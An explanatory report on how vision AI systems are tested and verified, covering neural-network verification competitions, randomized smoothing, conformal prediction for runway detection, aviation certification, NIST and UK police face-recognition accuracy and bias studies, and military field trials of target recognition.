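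Better tools keep track of how each unit depends on the pixels. They replace B with a straight line that never lies below it, here 0.75(x − y) + 0.15. The score is then at least 0.25x + 1.75y − 0.45. The lowest value of this bound, at x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, is 0, which just falls short of a proof.

An exact method considers separately the images where B is active and those where it is zero:

- If x is at least y, then B = x − y and the score is 2y − 0.3, which is at least 0.1.
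- If x is less than y, then B = 0 and the score is x + y − 0.3. Both pixels are at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. If the opponent can change each pixel by 0.3, the search finds a counterexample at x = 0.6 and y = 0.1, where the score is −0.1.

One uncertain unit creates two cases, 20 create about a million, and 100 create about 10³⁰. Practical tools avoid checking every case by using branch and bound, which calculates bounds for a large group of cases at once and divides the group only if the bounds are too loose. Even so, these tools often run out of time and return no answer.

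### What the best tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

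Solving a task means either proving the property or finding a counterexample, and 1,182 of the winner's answers were counterexamples. Nearly a third of the tasks also concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The winner's results on image classifiers give a better idea of what is possible in vision:

| Images | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
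|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects, with a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard the network is to verify. The winner solved every task for the largest network but only 61.5 per cent of those for the tiny transformers, whose calculations are harder to bound. These rows do not show how often a model is robust, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed images for which a basic method could easily prove robustness.

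Most of the proofs cover very small changes. In the transformer tasks, each pixel value can change by one level out of 255. In the indoor tasks, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The traffic-sign tasks allow changes of 1 to 15 levels, and no tool proved any of these tasks.

The competition also includes a simplified object detector for images 52 pixels square, and the winner proved 66 of the detector's 72 tasks. The property requires that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. Proving this does not rule out false boxes elsewhere in the image, so a detector that passed could still report trucks on empty ground.

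Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One such network classified 84 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that the network stayed correct on 66 per cent when each pixel value changed by up to 2 levels. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Verification was still slow. Across six networks trained this way, about 5 per cent of 60,000 tasks remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

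The verification software can also be wrong. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer marked incorrect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while no other tool reported more than 123. The task designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so these tasks were unlikely to expose a false proof.

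Vibecheck came second with 3,108 tasks solved and had no answers marked incorrect. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. An official should prefer a proof that two independently written tools agree on. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check step by step.

### Certificates from random noise

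Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's internal calculations. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes a majority vote. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image cannot overturn the result. The largest change that the certificate covers is:

Radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns the winning class to a noisy copy of the image. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

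The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by d ÷ σ standard deviations. This does the most harm when all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. The probability of the winning class then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The winning class's probability stays above one half until d reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

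With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by 0.32 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.0008, which is about a fifth of one level out of 255. Fog or a new camera can brighten every pixel by 10 levels, nearly 50 times as much. The certificate does not help much against patches either, because on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels it covers a change of about 2.4 levels per value, while a printed pattern could change each value by 50 levels or more.

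The certificate holds only with high probability because the tester has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If the classifier gets all of 1,000 copies right, the rule of three gives p of at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and a radius of 0.69. If it gets all of 100,000 copies right, the radius is 1.00, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by less than half. Stronger noise can give a larger radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise what is in the image.

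This method works on networks of any size, including those a tester can only query. However, the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the vendor's original model. To benefit from it in the field, the army would have to run the model on many noisy copies of every frame, and a small drone may not have enough computing power for that.

### Guarantees about the average

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to work out how much margin to add to a model's answers. Suppose the army's detector passes each box to a second program that identifies the type of truck, so the box has to contain the whole vehicle. The tester takes nine new images and measures how many pixels each box would have to grow on every side to do so:

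0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 15

To cover at least 80 per cent of future trucks, the tester sorts the values and finds the one at this position, rounded up:

Position = (number of calibration images + 1) × target coverage

This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 8 pixels, so the army enlarges every box by 8 pixels on each side. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among the other nine, so it has an 80 per cent chance of falling in one of the first eight.

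The calculation makes no assumption about how the detector works or what shape its errors take, but it does need a minimum number of images. With only nine images, 95 per cent coverage would require the tenth of nine values, which does not exist. The tester needs at least 19 images for that coverage, and at least 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on the new images being similar to the old ones. Suppose the detector's errors are twice as large at dusk, so the nine values become 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 30. A margin of 8 pixels then covers only five of the nine trucks, or 56 per cent, and the crew cannot tell from the enlarged boxes that coverage has fallen.

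The guaranteed coverage is also an average, so it can be met even when coverage is poor in some conditions. If four-fifths of the images are from daytime, coverage of 90 per cent by day and 40 per cent at night still averages 80 per cent. Adding a margin around each predicted box also does not help with objects for which the detector draws no box.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Engineers have applied both proofs and conformal prediction to systems that use a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. In a typical system, one network draws a box around the runway, another finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a program calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. If the box cuts off too many corners, the calculated position becomes unreliable.

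A detector can have this problem and still get high ordinary scores. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, researchers including a team at Airbus tested two detectors with mAP scores of 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100. When they counted a box as correct only if it also contained the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3.

They then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, with a target of 70 per cent coverage. They calculated a separate margin for each side of the box and allowed each side an error rate of 7.5 per cent, so that the four together could not exceed 30 per cent. Boxes grew by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and method. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, and the stricter score rose to between 53 and 57.

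A system that can cut off the runway in three images out of ten is far from ready to land an aircraft, and a higher target would require larger boxes. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the conditions in use. Each approach produces a long series of images of one runway in one kind of weather, so a 70 per cent average across many runways could include some approaches on which nearly every box fails.

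In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that camera movement would not change a model's answer. The group, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, studied a network that helps a pilot choose between landing and going around by deciding whether a runway is visible. The images were only 32 pixels square.

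Camera movement is difficult to describe as a limit on pixel changes. A slight turn can switch a pixel at the edge of a runway marking from black to white, and a limit loose enough to allow this at every pixel would also include many images that no camera could take. Durand and colleagues instead used the geometry of flat surfaces to calculate a curve showing how each pixel's value changes as the camera moves. Their program draws straight lines above and below each curve. It checks the curve at sample points, then uses a limit on the curve's steepness to move the lines far enough apart to enclose the parts between those points. A verification tool then propagates these bounds through the network.

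The proof succeeded for 16 per cent of test images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when it could rotate by 1 degree. An airliner on approach travels 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds, so proofs that allow shifts of that size around a few thousand photographs would leave most of the approach uncovered. The method also assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view, and the proofs do not cover fog, darkness or a dirty lens.

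The network may be right on the other images too. The straight lines still enclose some impossible images, so a proof can fail even when the network would give the right answer for every real camera position. The developers had also not trained this network to withstand camera movement, though larger movements are harder for any network. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of images with a proof fell from 76 per cent for sideways turns of up to 1 degree to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and none at 10.

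*LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a new collection of runway images, reports that other researchers have applied formal verification to the networks that locate points on the runway. It also notes that work on camera-based landing usually relies on private data or a single simulator and rarely describes the intended operating conditions in detail. Without that description, a regulator cannot tell which landings the evidence covers.

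### What aviation regulators ask for

DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, treats testing as only one part of verification because testing alone cannot show that errors are absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that developers of neural networks often fall back on scores from held-out data. Engineers can trace ordinary code to a written requirement, but not behaviour that a network has learned from images.

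The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill this gap. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI will be covered later. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

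In a summary for other aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, control over changes to the system, and checks that the data are well labelled and representative. A proof about small pixel changes or camera movements could add to the evidence of robustness, but the developer would still have to justify the choice of images and monitor the system in service.

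A more detailed engineering standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026 to publish ED-324/ARP6983, their guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the transport department's research library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

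### DARPA's search for broader guarantees

In 2024, DARPA launched Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to look for guarantees that extend beyond individual images. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the programme will test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do and when. The agency compares current evaluations to quizzes and argues that success on one set of questions does not guarantee success even on reworded versions of them.

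In the programme, theory teams develop mathematical predictions about the outputs of transformer models, and Kitware builds software to test those predictions, as Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* explains. The software is called the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit (MAGNET). The paper that introduced it, *MAGNET*, describes an early prototype that records each theoretical claim on a structured "evaluation card" and then runs repeatable experiments to test the claim.

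Suppose a theory predicts that a model's error on new satellite images will stay below 8 per cent if the images meet certain conditions. MAGNET would run the model on images that appear to meet them. If the error is 12 per cent and chance cannot explain the excess, either the theory is wrong or the images do not meet its conditions. If the error is 6 per cent, the prediction has passed one test but has not been proved.

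The programme initially focused on generative AI, but its tools may also become useful for testing vision models. Kitware's *GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) lists a May talk on formal guarantees for models that analyse geographic imagery, and says MAGNET can test models that handle text, images or both. On 10 July, researchers from the programme helped run a workshop in Seoul on connecting theory with evaluation.

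*Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), Kitware's 31 August account of that workshop, describes the use of AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is the most concrete development in the account, which gives no figures for how often the theories' predictions held. Lean can confirm that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the images from a particular drone satisfy them.

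## Face recognition tests on images vendors never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on government photographs that it does not release, so vendors cannot train on them. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs the tests itself. For a 2019 study, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

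### How NIST keeps its images hidden

Developers submit compiled software, which NIST can run without learning how it works. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it processes or contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to contact one, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports.

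Developers could still learn about the hidden images from their scores, so NIST limits how often it scores them. Under NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a developer may enter most tests only once every four months. This limit slows tuning to the test but does not rule it out, because the test runs indefinitely.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders, including vendors and buyers, from checking the test data for errors. NIST (2021) reports removing unsuitable images from one collection, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on walls behind the intended person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result, which showed that the earlier rates had been too high.

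An agency also has to check that it is buying the software NIST tested. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, the entries are prototypes from developers' research laboratories.

### Four error rates

Face recognition software does two different jobs. In a one-to-one comparison, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example a traveller and a passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a whole gallery, such as a police watchlist. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide presentation last updated in December 2025, defines two error rates for each:

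| Error rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold |
| False non-match rate | Share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that score below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate | Share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold |
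| False negative identification rate | Share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold |

Each developer uses its own scale for these scores, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product is not comparable to 0.6 in another, and neither means a 60 per cent probability of a match.

A search of a large gallery gives the software many chances to make a false match. If the comparisons are independent and the gallery holds N faces:

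False positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ ≈ N × false match rate

When the result is small, multiplying the false match rate by the number of faces on the watchlist gives the approximate chance of a false alert per search. With a false match rate of one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000 faces, that chance is about 1 per cent. If 30,000 people who are not on the list walk past a camera in a day, police can expect about 300 false alerts. With a million faces on the list, multiplying would give 100 per cent, but the actual chance per search is 63 per cent.

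Some software does not follow this formula. NIST notes that some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the gallery, while others search an index instead of comparing the photograph with every face. The false positive rate of such systems may barely rise as the gallery grows, so a tester has to measure it with real searches.

Searching a gallery also multiplies differences in false match rates between groups. In a NIST example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery has an 18 per cent chance of a false positive, compared with 0.8 per cent for a man, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

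### What NIST has found

The best algorithms miss very few people when the photographs are good. In July 2024 an NEC algorithm missed 0.15 per cent at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The one-to-one test has more than 350 entries, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 the one ranked 112th at comparing border photographs missed 1.08 per cent at a false match rate of one in a million. NIST was still updating the one-to-many test in August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance.

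Some algorithms still produce far more false positives for some demographic groups than for others. In its current one-to-many comparison, NIST searches a gallery of 727,975 border photographs for matches to 858,098 visa-style photographs. It groups people by sex and four regions of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for East European women produce a false positive. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 per cent. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

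Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. If false matches happen almost entirely within groups, the difference per comparison is about 60-fold. The 200-fold figure would therefore change with a different gallery.

The one-to-one results also vary by age. NIST set one algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At a rate of 1 in 72, a search against 100 other Nigerian women over 65 would have a 75 per cent chance of a false positive.

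NIST summarises such differences by dividing the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. If three groups have error rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, the geometric mean is 0.2 per cent and the result is 4. A system that is equally bad for every group gets a perfect 1, so a buyer also needs the error rates.

Misses and false matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on photography, for example when dark skin is poorly exposed or the camera is at the wrong height for a tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, for example because the training images included too few people from a group. When critics objected that NIST's photographs were better than those in real use, NIST conceded the point for misses but replied that the large differences in false matches did not depend on poor images.

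In December 2019 NIST published a study of these differences in nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers. It found that the accuracy of most of them varied widely across groups. Many of the photographs recorded country of birth but not race, so NIST used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2019). Some developers have since reduced the differences.

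The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replied that the ratios between groups' error rates were large but the rates themselves were small. False match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but on US mugshots only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1 per cent for any group. The paper cited a rate of 0.025 per cent for black men as an example.

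That is a reasonable defence for one-to-one checks, but NIST replies that false positive rates grow with the size of the gallery. At a rate of 0.025 per cent per comparison, a search against 10,000 other black men would have a 92 per cent chance of a false positive. An agency would need a much stricter threshold for searches, and would miss more people as a result. NIST recommends choosing the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

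### Volunteers at a mock checkpoint

NIST tests software on existing photographs, so its results don't cover the camera or the behaviour of the person in front of it. The Department of Homeland Security includes both in its scenario tests, in which volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint in Maryland. In these tests, a failure can come from the matching software or from a camera that never gets a usable picture.

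In autumn 2020, the department tested combinations of cameras and software on 582 volunteers. It reported that the median combination identified about 93 per cent of them without face masks and 77 per cent with masks, while the best identified nearly 100 per cent without masks and 96 per cent with them. These headline figures do not include a threshold or a false positive rate, so they do not show how often a system mistook one person for another.

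### Police cameras in public

The most realistic of the three designs, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), used police cameras on busy streets. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace V4 software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The 405 participants came mostly through agencies for film extras, with police cadets for the younger ages. They walked through the crowd during five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, and staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge after every walk.

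Mansfield later ran the recorded video against two sets of photographs. To count misses, the watchlist included the recruits. To count false alerts, it contained only about 178,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Each test covered about 4,000 walks. The last three columns give the number of recruits with at least one false alert:

| Threshold | Recognised | False positive rate | Asian | Black | White |
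|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The study's headline recognition rate is 89 per cent. Mansfield obtained it by loosening the face-detection settings and scoring the same video again, so the rate on new footage may be slightly lower.

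The camera and the crowd caused most of the misses. Mansfield also ran searches with nearly 4,000 still photographs of the recruits, and the right person ranked first every time. Only 13 of those matches scored below 0.653, so a threshold of 0.60 would have passed more than 99 per cent of them. On the street, the software recognised people on 91 per cent of walks when the crowd was thin and 85 per cent when it was dense. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77 per cent of people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91 per cent of taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones.

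All five days were sunny, so the study could not measure the effect of rain or darkness. It also left out the officers who would check each alert.

### Disputes over the 2023 study

Police and campaigners drew opposite conclusions from the same results. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasised that at some settings, the software's differences between groups are not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2023), which campaigns against live facial recognition, replied that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could only mitigate by choosing settings.

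At a threshold of 0.56, Black recruits made 29 per cent of the walks but were 22 of the 33 people with false alerts, an imbalance too large to be chance. At 0.60 and above, there were too few false alerts to measure an imbalance. A higher threshold protects people by making false alerts rarer for everyone, but it does not make the software treat groups alike.

The study counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. This is a weak standard when the sample is small. At a match threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83 per cent of walks and everyone else on 90 per cent, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points. With only 60 Black women in the study, the result is compatible with both no difference and a very serious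 one.

The 4,000 walks do not solve this problem, because the same person's walks are not independent. All 12 false alerts at the 0.60 threshold with looser face detection came from seven people. There were no false alerts at 0.64, but by the rule of three, with each of the 405 recruits as one trial, up to about 0.7 per cent of people could still trigger one over a similar series of walks against the 178,000 photographs.

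Watchlist size is also disputed. Mansfield used a very large watchlist to produce enough errors to study, then divided the false positive rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for 10,000 photographs. This gives about 1 false alert per 6,000 people, or four to six a day with the crowds at the London deployments. Scaling the rate by watchlist size is reasonable when errors are rare, but a real watchlist also has a different mix of people from the test one. For a watchlist of 10,000 that matched the mix of people arrested in London, Mansfield estimated that a threshold of 0.56 would give a false positive rate of 1 in 920 for Black women and below 1 in 10,000 for Asian women.

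### Later British tests

NPL has since tested other software on the material from 2022. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. Testers ran 3,513 searches for people in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not in it. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.91 per cent of the first group. But a search without a threshold always returns someone, even when the person is not in the gallery. Applying thresholds gave these results:

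| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The sample is small, but at a threshold of 0.80 the false positive rate for Black women is clearly far above the rate for White people, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 15 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but creates a different gap, because the software then finds 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of White people and 87 per cent of Black people.

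A false positive in a database search usually puts someone in the gallery at risk, because that person may become a suspect. NPL argues that the choice of people police search for can affect who appears among the false candidates more than the software's bias does. Black women made up 37 per cent of the false top candidates with equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, but 9 per cent with searches in proportion to arrests.

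Black women accounted for only about 1 per cent of those arrests, however, so even 9 per cent is a large over-representation. The test gallery somewhat exaggerates this, because a sixth of its photographs were of Black women, probably a far higher share than in the real database.

The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did not test this, since no officers reviewed the candidate matches. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and expected the work to begin before the end of March 2026. NPL (2025) tested an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service. The Home Office plans to use the results to choose the� service's settings and train its operators.

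In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of another vendor's software. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 89 per cent of people, with an estimated 1 false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000. NPL judged it equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50 with the same watchlist, NPL judged it not equitable, because false alerts differed significantly between groups and exceeded 1 in 1,000 for the worst-affected group. A verdict of "equitable" therefore applies to one combination of software, threshold and watchlist, and a force that enlarges its watchlist needs to check again.

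Reusing the 2022 material makes vendors easier to compare. With both products at a recognition rate of 89 per cent, Corsight's false positive rate against the full gallery was about 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent for NEC. But those errors came from three people for Corsight and seven for NEC, too few to rank the products. Anything unusual about these recruits, or about the five sunny days, also affects every test that uses the material.

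### Why the three designs disagree

| | NIST | Homeland Security, 2020 | NPL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Stored photographs | New pictures at a mock checkpoint | Video from police cameras |
| Sample | 858,098 search photographs in the group comparison | 582 volunteers | 405 recruits, about 4,000 walks |
| Threshold | Set for a chosen false positive rate | Not in the headline results | 0.60 |
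| People missed | 0.15% (NEC, 2024) | 7% without masks, 23% with masks (median) | 11% |

NEC's software missed people about 70 times as often on the street as in NIST's test. The software versions, galleries and false positive rates differed, but NPL's results with still photographs suggest that the camera and crowd were the main reasons. Officials should not use a NIST miss rate to predict how many wanted people a street camera will find.

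NIST and NPL both found that some software produced more false positives among Black or African and Asian people, so their results on demographic differences differ less than their conclusions suggest. NIST has enough searches to measure rare errors in each group. NPL concentrated on thresholds and watchlists that police might use, and its few hundred recruits produced almost no errors at those settings. NIST's data are better for detecting bias in an algorithm, while a street test is better for estimating how many people its errors will affect.

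### NIST's new platform for hidden tests

In July 2026 NIST extended hidden testing beyond faces with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can submit models for NIST to score. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme began with three tests and results from one model, and may eventually grow to hundreds of tasks.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes its three initial tasks as image analysis with large vision-language models, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The public safety task concerns events in video. None of these tasks covers military target detection, face matching or baggage screening, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

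An agency could fill that gap by supplying its own images. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for government material that is sensitive but not classified. That protection could be enough for baggage X-rays, but classified drone footage would need a hidden test somewhere else.

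## Field trials and records from use

Even NIST's hidden tests score models on stored images. In an operational test, the army flies its own drone, its own crew watches the screen, and other soldiers hide from it. The result depends on every step between the vehicle and the crew's report. Suppose the detector marks 92 per cent of the vehicles that come into view, the operator acts on 85 per cent of those boxes, and 80 per cent of the operator's reports arrive before the vehicle has moved on. If the steps are independent:

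Share of vehicles reported in time = 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.63

Raising the detector's recall to 97 per cent would lift the result to 66 per cent, while getting the operator to act on 95 per cent of correct boxes would lift it to 70 per cent. A test on stored images can't show that the army should spend its money on a better screen.

A field exercise can also include an opponent who adapts to the detector. Soldiers can notice that the drone detects vehicles poorly under trees and park there the next day, whereas the drivers in a set of stored test images were not reacting to this detector.

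Field trials produce small samples. If an exercise includes 30 vehicles and the crew finds 26, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 70 to 95 per cent, and it is wider if the vehicles travelled in a few convoys. Testers also lose control over the conditions. When a crew misses a truck under netting at dusk, near the end of a shift, nobody can tell which of the three caused the miss. Testers can recover some control by planning the runs in advance and having the same crews fly half of them without the detector. The difference between the two halves shows what the model contributes. Testers also need a GPS tracker on every vehicle so that they know which ones the crew missed.

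Armies seldom publish detailed results from field trials, and they have a good reason: an enemy who knew the conditions in which a detector fails could use them to hide from it. But this leaves outsiders with only announcements to rely on.

### The US Army's trials

The US Army uses the term aided target recognition (AiTR) for software that marks possible targets for a soldier. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an early trial on small drones at Fort Irwin, California. The programme's lead reported that a drone launched itself, searched an area and sent back the targets it detected without further human input. A squad leader called it "a game changer". The Army had not yet fielded the technology.

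*Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, an Army release on EIN Presswire, reports that at the 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, two drones with infrared sensors found and reported a threat, and a third carried out the strike. It also describes a separate demonstration in which a munition launched from a crewed aircraft identified and destroyed its target on its own. That autumn, ExecutiveGov reported that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tested AiTR with an operational unit and used soldiers' feedback to adapt it to new missions.

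These accounts are evidence that the equipment worked on at least some occasions when soldiers used it outdoors. They don't give the number of targets, the share that the software found or the number of false alarms. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Army trains its models on images from many environments so that they can spot camouflaged targets in poor conditions. That is the Army's aim, and a trial would have to show whether the models achieve it. The work with the operational unit was partly development. Soldiers' feedback is valuable for that, but each change produces a version that earlier trials did not cover.

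The C5ISR Center will next run a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with the Army's Aviation and Missile Center. Before the flights, the C5ISR Center is combining AiTR with software that lets several drones work as a team. ExecutiveGov gives no date or pass mark for the test.

Teams of drones will make the results harder to interpret. Netting that hides a truck from one drone will probably hide it from the others, so if each drone misses a truck 30 per cent of the time, all five drones in a team could miss it close to 30 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it only 0.2 per cent of the time. The five may also raise up to five times as many false alarms, unless the software recognises when they are reporting the same rock. Testers at Yuma would therefore need to count the trucks found and the distinct false alarms for the whole team, over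 empty ground as well as around the targets.

### Requirements in metres and seconds

A call for proposals that closed on 15 May 2026 shows how a buyer can describe performance without mAP. In Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology asked for software to help gun turrets on vehicles shoot down small drones. The software should detect a drone at about 600 metres, and the turret should engage it at no less than about 100 metres. The call mentions drones moving at under 30 metres a second "or faster". For one flying straight at the vehicle at 30 metres a second:

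Time available = (600 − 100) ÷ 30 = 17 seconds

In those 17 seconds the software has to classify the drone, the operator has to decide, and the turret has to turn and fire. If the software first detects the drone at 400 metres, only 10 seconds remain. An mAP score does not measure how early in a drone's approach the software first detects it correctly.

Testers can also use distances to work out which object sizes matter in the image. If a camera spreads a 10-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a drone 30 centimetres wide is about 33 pixels wide at 100 metres and between 5 and 6 pixels wide at 600 metres. A high score on close-up pictures of drones would be nearly irrelevant to the requirement.

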